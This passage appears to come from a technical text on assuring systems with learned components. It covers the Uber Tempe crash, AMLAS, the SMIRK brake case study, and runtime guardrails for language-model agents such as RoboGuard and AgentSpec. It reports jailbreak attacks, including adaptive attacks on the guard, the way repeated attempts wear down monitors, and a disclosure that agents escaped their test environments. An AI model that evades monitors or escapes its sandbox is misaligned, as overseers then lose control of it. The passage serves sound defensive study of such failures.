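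The car in the braking example could use such certificates to respond to rain. Suppose that the sensor guarantees an error of at most 2 m in clear air and 5 m in rain, and that the brakes guarantee 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. In rain, the trigger distance at 20 m/s rises from 45.2 m to

5 + 2.0 + 20.3²/(2 × 3) = 75.7 m.

If the sensor's certificate covers only distances up to 60 m, the car must slow to about 17.5 m/s. It must also detect the rain and slow down before it needs the longer stopping distance, so the rain detector becomes part of the safety argument.

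These certificates automate only the matching, and people remain in charge of the underlying arguments. *DEIS* (2021) outlines further steps, in which a system would run its own tests during operation, then change those tests, and eventually revise its own hazard analysis. It describes the last step as "today hardly conceivable". Revising the hazard analysis would mean deciding which harms matter, which people already find hard to do in advance.

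### When sound modules make an unsafe system

Schneider and colleagues warn that a combination of safe components is not automatically safe. The four contracts for the car show one reason, because they rest on an unstated assumption that the road is level. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity adds about 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration and takes about 1 m/s² from its braking, so the car needs a trigger distance of 56 m. If engineers tested the brakes and the motor on a flat track, both modules would look sound, but neither would meet its guarantee on the same hill.

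Such shared causes matter much more when an argument relies on one component to back up another, as with redundant perception systems, than when it relies on every contract holding. If the car is safe whenever all four contracts hold, and each contract fails on at most one trip in 10,000, then the car is unsafe on at most four trips in 10,000, even if one cause can break several contracts. But the failure rate for each contract has to include trips with hills.

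Circular reasoning is another danger. Suppose two drivers each promise to brake if the other does. If neither brakes, both have kept their promises. Similarly, the planner's team might leave out an acceleration limiter because they expect the regulator to catch anything dangerous, while the regulator's team calculates 45.2 m by assuming the 3 m/s² acceleration limit in the planner's contract. Each module's safety argument then relies on the other's, with no limiter to enforce the assumed limit.

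Components can safely depend on each other if they take turns. The ferry's planner relies on the positioning system to carry out its commands, and the positioning system relies on the planner to send them. If the ferry starts in a safe state and each command depends only on what has already happened, engineers can prove safety one step at a time, as in the Simplex argument.

Interactions can also create hazards that no component has on its own. McGeorge and Glomsrud say that such failures are very hard to find unless assessors also have a model of which parts of the system can act and what authority they have over one another. The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved this kind of failure.

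### The disabled emergency brake in Tempe

The Volvo that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had added a computer that drove the car, and Volvo's emergency brake switched off whenever that computer was in control. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which reported them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to misinterpret signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent braking commands.

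In contract terms, the Volvo emergency brake relied on the assumptions that no other radar on the car used its frequencies and that no other computer sent braking commands. Both were true of an ordinary Volvo, but adding Uber's equipment made them false. The engineers knew about the conflict and avoided it by disabling the emergency brake, but nothing else fully replaced it.

Uber's own system braked much less readily. If avoiding a collision required braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second before acting. This allowed time to rule out a false alarm and for the human operator to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. If its maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision after that, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car only gradually.

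In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second. Even without the delay, the brakes could not have reached their full strength of 7 m/s² in time, because deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach that level.

The safety of the car therefore depended on the operator. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. Disabling the Volvo brake, delaying emergency braking and removing an operator all relied on the one remaining operator to watch the road, which might have made each change seem acceptable on its own. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a video.

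The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that disabling the Volvo system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

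The Volvo brake would probably have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the brake prevented the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model at the same speed, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

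After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake. Volvo's automatic braking system could then stay enabled while Uber's computer drove. Uber also removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in the car.

A modular assurance case could have exposed the gap before the crash. Disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking would have removed a module supporting the claim that the car brakes for pedestrians, and someone would have had to explain what replaced it. But this works only if someone keeps the case up to date and has the authority to stop the tests. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no organisation-wide safety plan.

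## Evidence for the module that contains the learned component

The module that contains the learned component needs its own evidence, even when a regulator supervises the component. Engineers must show how often the component creates hazards, how often it triggers needless interventions, and whether it meets the assumptions in its contract.

Suppose a car is allowed two accidents per million hours, one from hazards that the regulator misses and one from needless stops. If one needless stop in a thousand causes a collision, the car can make one such stop every 1,000 hours. If the regulator averts 95% of hazards, the network can create one hazard every 50,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 hours of testing without a hazard. Without the regulator, the network could create only one hazard per million hours, and the test would take about three million hours. How much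 testing the regulator saves depends on the share of hazards it averts, which engineers have to measure with the network they intend to use.

The contract may also contain promises that no other component enforces. For example, if the regulator's safety argument assumes one proposal per step, someone has to show that the learned component never sends more than one.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for assembling evidence for the module that contains the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with an argument that becomes part of the assurance case.

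| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's design assigns to it | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model capture the intent of the assigned ones | Expert reviews or simulations |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Data requirements, a log of how engineers produced the data, and checks of the data |
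| Learning | The development process is sound, and the model meets its requirements in the developers' own tests | A development log and internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no influence on training | Separate tests or formal proofs |
| Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the system | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

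Engineers may go through the stages several times. If the model fails verification, for example, they may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirements.

A regulator matters most in the first stage, when engineers decide how much of the system's safety depends on the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements for that component if another component without machine learning backs it up. Human oversight can also count, but engineers then have to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. In the argument for the component, engineers assume that this division of responsibility is right, and they have to justify it in the case for the whole system. If they overstate what the regulator can do, the component can pass every later stage against requirements that are too weak.

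In the requirements stage, engineers translate a goal such as "identify pedestrians near the crossing" into quantities they can measure in a model's output. Overall accuracy is rarely enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph.

Two examples from Hawkins and colleagues show why data need their own stage. Men supplied 93.6% of the data for a DeepMind model that detects kidney failure, so its reported accuracy may not hold for women. In another study, a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled their disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

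*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it goes into service. An adaptor that retrains the model in service therefore needs further evidence, such as tests under an approved change plan.

### A worked case: the SMIRK emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator, and publishes the complete case, including its 34 documents and data sets. SMIRK acts as a regulator for a human driver, but its trigger contains a neural network.

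When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the detection before the car brakes. The cage combines simple rules with an autoencoder, which is used to detect images unlike the training data. An alarm from the cage prevents braking, so a false alarm can lead to a pedestrian's death.

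The operational design domain is a rural road on a clear day, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The researchers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking when there is no pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They judged that a driver could often compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do almost nothing about ghost braking. Compensating for a missed pedestrian depends on the driver watching the road, which the operator in Tempe was not doing.

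**Requirements.** The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Within 80 m, it must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. The researchers took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was adequate, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of accidents.

The simulator had eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids. The researchers generated 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes. They used each human figure in only one data set: two men and a woman for training the network, another man and woman for the developers' own tests, and a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification.

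**Learning and verification.** Engineers from a company that had not developed the network carried out the verification.

| | Limit | Developers' tests, network alone | Developers' tests, with cage | Verification, network alone | Verification, with cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

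In the developers' tests, the cage removed nearly all the false detections and caused only 20 additional misses. In verification, which used separate data, it removed 307 false detections within 80 m but caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m.

The published breakdown also shows that the construction worker accounts for 2,546, or 92%, of the additional misses caused by the cage. Each pedestrian figure appears in about a third of the verification images. If that proportion holds within 50 m, the system missed him in about 8.5% of the images of him at that range, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK passed because the limit applied only to the average. Without the cage, the network almost never missed him. The autoencoder had been trained on three people in ordinary clothes, which is evidently why it rejected him more often. The cage also treats any object it has rejected once as an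 anomaly from then on, so one wrong rejection can prevent the car from braking for that person at all.

The average rate of false detections is just as misleading. It was low only because nearly all the images showed people. Subtracting the results for the three people from the totals leaves 456 false detections in about 1,000 images of the cube and the pyramid, so the network alone mistook these shapes for pedestrians almost half the time. On a real road, where a car meets many objects that are not pedestrians, that error could cause frequent ghost braking. The cage addressed this serious problem by rejecting every shape, although it also created another problem.

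**Deployment.** The researchers then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once. The car braked every time and avoided a collision in 23 scenarios. In one of the others, it was travelling at 16 m/s and hit a person at 15.99 m/s. That person had started 20 m away and run towards the car, which would have needed 25.6 m to stop at the 5 m/s² used in the braking example. The test still counted as a success because the requirement was to start braking.

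The car also braked for the construction worker in all four of his scenarios, but four successes rule out only failure rates above about 53% at 95% confidence, so the doubt about him remains. The car never braked for a shape in 26 runs, half of them with small random changes. Even if those runs had been a random sample, they would rule out only braking rates above about 11% at the same confidence.

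SMIRK is good evidence that engineers can carry out the AMLAS method from beginning to end, and that separate verification data can expose problems. It provides little evidence of how safe such a brake would be on a real road, and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### A template for a monitor with machine learning

A learned monitor like SMIRK's cage needs an assurance argument of its own. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed templates for such arguments for the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One covers a safety monitor for an autonomous system with at least one learned element. The monitor consists of three guards and a set of recovery actions:

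- an environmental guard, which in a car might check for fog;
- a health guard, which might check for a dirty camera lens;
- a behaviour guard, which might check whether the planned path crosses a pavement.

The argument has to show that each guard detects the problems assigned to it and that the recovery actions work. It also needs a side claim that the guards together are enough, which justifies the step from the subclaims to the main claim. Even if each of the three guards is good on its own, a hazard may fall outside all of them, or one cause may disable several. Adding guards can also increase needless interventions. If each guard wrongly interrupts one trip in 100, together they may wrongly interrupt up to three in 100.

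Bloomfield and colleagues record doubts about an argument as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Suppose SMIRK's case claimed that the system misses at most 7% of nearby pedestrians, whatever they look like. The construction worker's results would rebut that claim. Having only three people in the verification data would undercut it, even if the results for all three had been excellent.

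Engineers answer each defeater with further evidence or change the claim. They might add construction workers to the training data, test the new version on people in other unusual clothing, or limit the claim to people in ordinary clothes. Limiting the claim moves the problem to the operational design domain, because engineers cannot control what pedestrians wear.

Some doubts remain, and there is no agreed way to quantify them. A test may give 95% statistical confidence, but that figure does not include the chance that the test images were unrepresentative or that the team misunderstood the requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues call how to combine such doubts a research topic, and they expect that in many cases assessors will simply judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough.

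### Claims about ethics

An ethics case needs claims that no test of the learned component can establish. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose a template called PRAISE. Its top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable, which they define as a use to which no affected group could reasonably object. Four principles, familiar from medical ethics, supply the main subclaims:

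- Beneficence: the system benefits the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it does not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: people can still live and act according to their own reasons.
- Justice: the distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy is fair.

Transparency, both about the system and about how its developers assured it, supports all four.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. Suppose such a service reduced serious injuries from 100 to 80 a year, but injuries to cyclists rose from 20 to 30. A safety claim about the total would be true, but the justice claim would fail unless cyclists gained something that made up for the added risk. Passengers get a ride in return for their risk, while cyclists may get nothing. A regulator that keeps every car within its envelope does not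 resolve this, because the envelope does not specify who should bear the remaining risk.

The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. Engineers can count injuries, but they cannot measure whether an objection is reasonable. Porter and colleagues therefore want affected people to help write and check each case, and they stress that the template is meant to support human judgement rather than replace it with a calculation. Much still depends on who decides what is reasonable. A company could consult cyclists and then dismiss their objection, although if it published the case, it would at least have to give its reasons.

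### What standards and authorities accept

Standards for aircraft and road vehicles all allow a regulator to reduce the demands on a learned component, but they differ in how large a reduction they allow.

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard revised in 2021, is the most favourable because it deals specifically with runtime assurance. However, the usual development process still requires a network behind a level A regulator to meet at least level C. Fenn and colleagues add that the process allows this reduction only once. If engineers have already lowered the level of a whole system because the aircraft has an independent backup, they cannot use a regulator to justify lowering it again for a network inside that system.

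Fenn and colleagues also doubt that aviation would accept a proposal from the car industry to tolerate more uncertainty from a learned component when the situation seems less risky. Aircraft must keep a margin for conditions that nobody foresaw. Repeatedly giving up a little of that margin for better performance could also leave a system far riskier than the one an authority approved.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning, covering Level 1, in which the system assists a human. A second issue in 2024 added Level 2, in which people and the system work as a team, and in November 2025 EASA put formal proposals on trustworthy AI out for consultation. When developers cannot fully assure or explain a model,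 the concept paper lets them address the remaining risk with measures such as output monitoring and a conventional backup. A regulator, such as a monitor or backup, can therefore compensate for specific gaps in the evidence, but it does not give developers a general exemption from producing that evidence.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less than a full international standard. Like AMLAS, it starts from the safety requirements that the vehicle's design assigns to the AI system. A regulator can reduce those requirements if engineers justify relying on it for part of the vehicle's safety.

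UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a trend towards standards that set objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. Such standards allow a developer to argue that weaker evidence about the network is enough when a regulator is in place, but the developer has to defend that argument in the safety case.

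Flexibility of this kind helps only if people know how much risk is acceptable. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when a vehicle has no fault, gives no guidance on setting numerical limits for the risk from unknown situations. A developer who follows the standard's process may therefore still have to choose the number that decides whether the car passes. SMIRK took its 93% requirement from an example, which can easily happen when nobody has a better source.

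The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, offers objectives for autonomous systems in any industry. One is that a system should tolerate inputs unlike those in its training data, and a regulator could help it do so. Developers may treat an objective superficially if they can justify this with evidence. The club revised the list after several projects used it, but did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use".

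### Arguing for a decision already made

People usually write an assurance case for a system that they have built and want to use, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour and stop when the argument seems complete. A British inquiry found in 2009 that this kind of thinking had ruined the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A Nimrod had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

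Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt and, as a remedy, suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates, and used the feedback to revise them. This suggests that the technique produces useful criticism, but does not show whether the technique changes decisions about real systems.

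Independent review is another remedy, and SMIRK offers some evidence for it. The separate verification revealed how many pedestrians the cage rejected, but it did not lead anyone to question the result for the construction worker, and it missed a more basic inconsistency. One requirement says that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. At most 1% of sequences may therefore fail, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK met the report's limit but not the requirement as written. One of the two figures may be a typing error. Either way, Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met all its requirements.

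Outsiders can find such problems only because the researchers published the requirements and detailed results. Even in this project, the companies were reluctant to be named in the work because they feared liability, so the researchers removed most traces of who had contributed what. A manufacturer with a commercial product has stronger reasons to keep its case private, and then only reviewers it has chosen or an authority could check it.

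*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines independent review with continuous updating. Developers would use software to build the safety case and to add new results from tests and operation. An authority or an accredited third party would check it, and a registry would store each approved version so that others could trace the changes. The researchers apply their approach to a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. This example shows how people could use the approach, but it does not show that the approach catches errors other safety cases miss. There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies leads to safer decisions.

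Updating can also become a way to defend the original decision if the developer explains away each bad result. This is harder if the case states in advance which results would defeat it. In the illustration at the start of this section, the car is allowed an average of one needless stop every 1,000 hours, or ten in 10,000 hours. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, the chance of 16 or more needless stops in 10,000 hours would be less than 5%. The developer could state in the case that 16 needless stops in the first 10,000 hours will suspend the claim, and give someone outside the project the authority to enforce this.

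## Supervising systems built on language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. If a robot follows the model's plan, or a computer runs the model's commands, the model is a learned component whose mistakes can do damage. Engineers call such a system an agent.

The car in the braking example was easy to supervise because its action was a single number, an equation gave the action's effect, harm depended on distance, and the car could stop. A language-model agent that writes its own programs has no fixed list of possible actions. No equation predicts what someone will do after reading an email the agent sends. Harm may depend on what an action means, since a robot that fetches a hammer could be helping with a repair or arming an attacker. Stopping the agent may not help, because that does not recall an email already sent.

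Engineers can recover some of the car's advantages by letting the model act only through certain functions and checking each call it makes. The envelope is then a set of rules about those calls.

### RoboGuard: rules fitted to the scene

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a regulator called RoboGuard for robots that follow a language model's plans. The planner can use only certain functions, such as "go to", and the robot keeps a map of the regions, objects and people it has found. RoboGuard has two stages:

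1. A second language model reads the map and the designer's general rules, such as a rule against harming people. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the scene and writes the result as constraints in temporal logic. It never receives the user's request, which makes it harder for a malicious user to manipulate.
2. Conventional software reads the proposed plan one action at a time and checks it against the constraints.

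Suppose the map shows a person in region 3. The second model might generate the constraint □¬(go to region 3), where ¬ means "not". The software would then reject a plan to visit region 1 and then region 3, because the second action breaks the constraint.

The researchers prove that the second stage enforces the constraints whatever the planner proposes. The proof establishes premise 5 only for the constraints that the second model wrote. Arkin's team chose the ethical governor's rules before a mission. In RoboGuard, a learned component writes part of the envelope while the robot is running, so premise 1 depends on how well that component interprets each scene. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating a model that writes specifications as an assistant rather than an authority, and checking that its output is consistent, is linked to the system's requirements and matches observed behaviour.

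The team tested RoboGuard on seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit, colliding with a person and finding a weapon. Each type of attack had 210 trials, covering ten wordings of each task in three simulated environments. Some attacks were "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
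| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak, designed against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak, designed with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| Automated jailbreak, designed with access to the map and the constraints | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. The paper's headline attack success rate of under 3% excludes the strongest attacker, who succeeded in about 11 of 210 trials. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts raise the risk in the same way for any regulator that judges proposals one at a time.

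The failures came from missing or inadequate constraints. The right constraint sometimes depended on the second model recognising that a hammer could serve as a weapon. In the office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when this model reasoned step by step, 12.8% when it did not, and 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random. The theorem applied equally to all three versions, so it is weak evidence of how safe the robot is.

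On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 jailbreaks, all of which had worked without it. At 95% confidence, this rules out only jailbreak success rates above about 8%. In one demonstration, the planner was told to find a person and collide with them. Nobody was on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a constraint once it found someone. RoboGuard therefore cannot protect people who are missing from the map (premise 3). The safe tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they did not test whether the robot could still approach a person to help them.

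The paper describes the second stage as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but its algorithm either accepts the whole plan or returns the constraints instead. The constraints rule out actions but do not supply a new plan. A robot that stays where it is will usually do no harm, unless it is blocking an emergency exit.

### AgentSpec: written rules for tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which people can write the rules themselves. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, and the recipient is not a family member, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider. The conditions are short programs. In tests, they took under 3 ms to evaluate, while an agent's whole task took about 10 to 25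 seconds.

The researchers gave 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, to an agent that writes and runs Python programs. They wrote an AgentSpec rule for each category. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. If we leave out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested fault, the share rises to 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. Of the 31 remaining misses, 22 were among the 25 programs in the category for indirect leaks of secrets, such as through a program's running time.

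When AgentSpec flagged a program, it prompted the user to decide whether to proceed, and the researchers acted as the user. They judged 58 of the 333 programs harmless and let them run. A user who answers such prompts all day may be less careful, so the test is better evidence that AgentSpec detects risky programs than that it prevents harm.

The researchers also tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robot arm. Without AgentSpec, the agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which permits pouring only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. It is cautious by default because it blocks pouring onto anything its writers forgot to list.

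Rules that a language model wrote were less reliable. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of the others got through because a rule recognised only the sensitive files named in its examples and allowed similar files to be deleted. Another rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant. A third made a self-driving car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², this rule prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle only at speeds up to about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

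*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems with stronger reported results on some tests. VeriGuard verifies a policy in advance and then monitors whether the agent follows it, which reduces the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions and had no violations in retail and airline tests. Bensalem and colleagues object that both systems check only whether a plan fits the user's intentions and the rules, not whether it is safe in the agent's surroundings.

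### Three layers of checks

They propose three layers instead, each with its own assume-guarantee contract:

- The user layer checks the plan before the system observes its surroundings. The plan must do what the user asked and comply with policies and ethical rules, and the user must have the authority to request it.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to check that current conditions fall within the operational design domain. It also decides how much the agent may do without further approval.
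- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements and corrects unsafe ones, for example with control barrier functions.

In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit residents in rooms 12, 15 and 18 and to bring them water if they need it. The user layer rejects any plan that omits the water or takes the robot through a bathroom while the robot's cameras are on. The operational layer cancels the visit to room 15, where a medical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor. If furniture blocks the way in room 18, the functional layer reports this to the layers above so the system can make a new plan.

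Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, so the system is safe if all three guarantees hold. Let U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. Then

*P*(safe) = *P*(U) × *P*(O | U) × *P*(F | U and O),

where *P*(O | U) is the probability that O holds if U does. The paper's illustrative values give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one task in seven would be unsafe. Engineers who know only the overall probability for each layer, here 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, can still claim that the system is safe with probability at least

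0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

Strengthening two layers cannot fully make up for a weak third. If the operational layer's probability fell to 0.75, this lower bound would be only 0.73 even if both of the others were raised to 0.99.

The paper's tighter lower bound is actually an upper bound. The calculation adds to 0.77 the probability that both layers in a pair fail, 0.02 for each of the three pairs, which gives 0.83. Adding the pairs corrects for counting shared failures twice, but it leaves failures of all three layers out of the count. The paper's own exact value is 0.826, so an engineer who relied on 0.83 as a lower bound would overstate the system's safety. The exact value should also match the 0.857 from the chain rule, but it doesn't, because the illustrative inputs contradict each other.

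Measuring real probabilities would be difficult because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, while standard statistical methods assume independent samples. Bensalem and colleagues add that engineers would have to estimate the probabilities again whenever they replaced the language model.

### Is the structure required?

The paper gives a formal proof that an adequate system needs at least three layers, but the proof starts from requirements that almost contain the conclusion. It requires the system to approve a plan's meaning before observing the surroundings, approve the conditions only after receiving sensor data, and approve the movements only once the robot moves. The proof also treats a single component that performs all three checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no working design could count as a counterexample.

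The proof does show that a check that runs before the robot observes a room cannot guarantee anything that depends on what is in the room, because the same plan may be safe in one room and dangerous in another. However, the paper argues for, but does not prove, the requirement to settle a plan's meaning before any observation. RoboGuard gives a reason to doubt that requirement, because whether going to region 3 breaks a rule against harming people depends on who is there. The functional layer is also of little use when an agent deletes a file, since there is no movement to correct. Three layers seem a sensible division for a robot, but the paper reports no experiments that compare them with fewer.

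### What chatbots can borrow from robotics

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, apply ideas from control engineering to conversation. The state *s* includes the conversation so far, and the action *a* is the chatbot's next reply. The reply is admissible if

*f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) ∈ *S* for every possible *ξ*,

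where *ξ* covers the user's reaction and anything else outside the system's control, and *f* gives the next state. This definition makes safety a property of the whole conversation. A chatbot can drift into a harmful role through a series of replies that each look acceptable, which a filter that judges one reply at a time may miss.

Their system, the Grounded Observer, approximates this definition with scores. In one example, the user seems very frustrated, so the reply needs an empathy score of at least 0.50. The observer rejects a reply that scores 0.21 and has the model write another. It accepts a score of 0.47 if the designer allows a tolerance of 0.05, but not if the tolerance is 0.01. After a set number of failures, the system can use a prepared reply.

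Ramnauth and colleagues have used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They acknowledge that it provides no absolute guarantee. Repeated attempts weaken the observer, as they weaken RoboGuard. A reply can also score highly for empathy without helping anyone.

### Deleting a file

File deletion suits this kind of supervision well. Suppose an agent is clearing disk space and the regulator must prevent the permanent loss of a protected file. The regulator can turn every deletion into a move to a holding area that the agent cannot change, and the fallback is to move the file back. The recoverable set then has a simple boundary, which is the free space in the holding area. If 100 GB is free, the regulator can accept the deletion of one 60 GB file but must refuse a second until a person makes room. Refusing a deletion is nearly always harmless. After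 an accepted deletion, another program may fail while the file is missing, and restoring the file does not undo that failure.

The regulator must cover every way of destroying a file. Wang and colleagues suggest a condition that searches the agent's program for a delete command, but a program can also destroy a file by overwriting it. A regulator inside the operating system could intercept both operations, however the program is written. Engineers also need evidence that the agent cannot bypass the regulator, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their intended test environments. Wang and colleagues' own AgentSpec rule against deleting sensitive files remains untested, because the agent ran no code in response to any of the 30 instructions to delete them. The only evidence about deletion comes from the rules o1 wrote, which missed files that were not in their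 examples.

Many other software actions are harder to reverse. A regulator can leave time to cancel them by holding an email for ten minutes or a payment until the end of the day. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for example if an agent has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another. Databases avoid this by making both steps take effect together or not at all. If an action allows neither delay nor reversal, the check beforehand has to provide all the protection.

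### Advising a distressed person

Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. The model proposes a sympathetic reply suggesting that they get some rest and return to the problem tomorrow. A check for politeness and explicit references to self-harm might pass this reply, though it could leave someone in danger alone overnight.

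People can reasonably disagree about what the envelope should require here. A rule to alert the emergency services at any sign of danger might save a life, but it might also send the police to someone who only wanted to talk and discourage them from confiding in anyone again. The care robot that had to choose between calling for help and respecting a refusal faced the same conflict, but it could at least detect a fall.

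A chatbot may have only the user's words as evidence, and someone in danger and someone exaggerating can write the same sentence. The limit Wan and colleagues proved for regulators with imperfect sensors applies here. If the evidence is identical, a regulator that allows the ordinary reply in at most 5% of dangerous cases must withhold it in at least 95% of harmless ones. Asking a question may help the chatbot distinguish the two cases, much as slowing down gives the taxiing aircraft time to check its position.

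The formal definition of an admissible reply does not help much either. If *ξ* includes everything that a distressed person might do, no reply, including silence, is safe in every case. Excluding the worst reactions limits the guarantee to people who do not react that way. An observer that follows the whole conversation may still be useful, but the evidence for it would have to come from studies of what happens to users.

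The regulator also has no obvious fallback. Ending the conversation could be the most harmful response. Engineers can easily verify a prepared message with a helpline number, but Ramnauth and colleagues warn that generic or badly judged guidance can worsen distress. Handing over to trained staff is probably better, if enough are available. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger, and the regulator detects 95% of these but flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would miss 50 dangerous ones and flag about 50,900, of which only 950 would be dangerous. At 20 minutes each, the flagged conversations would take about 17,000 hours of staff time.
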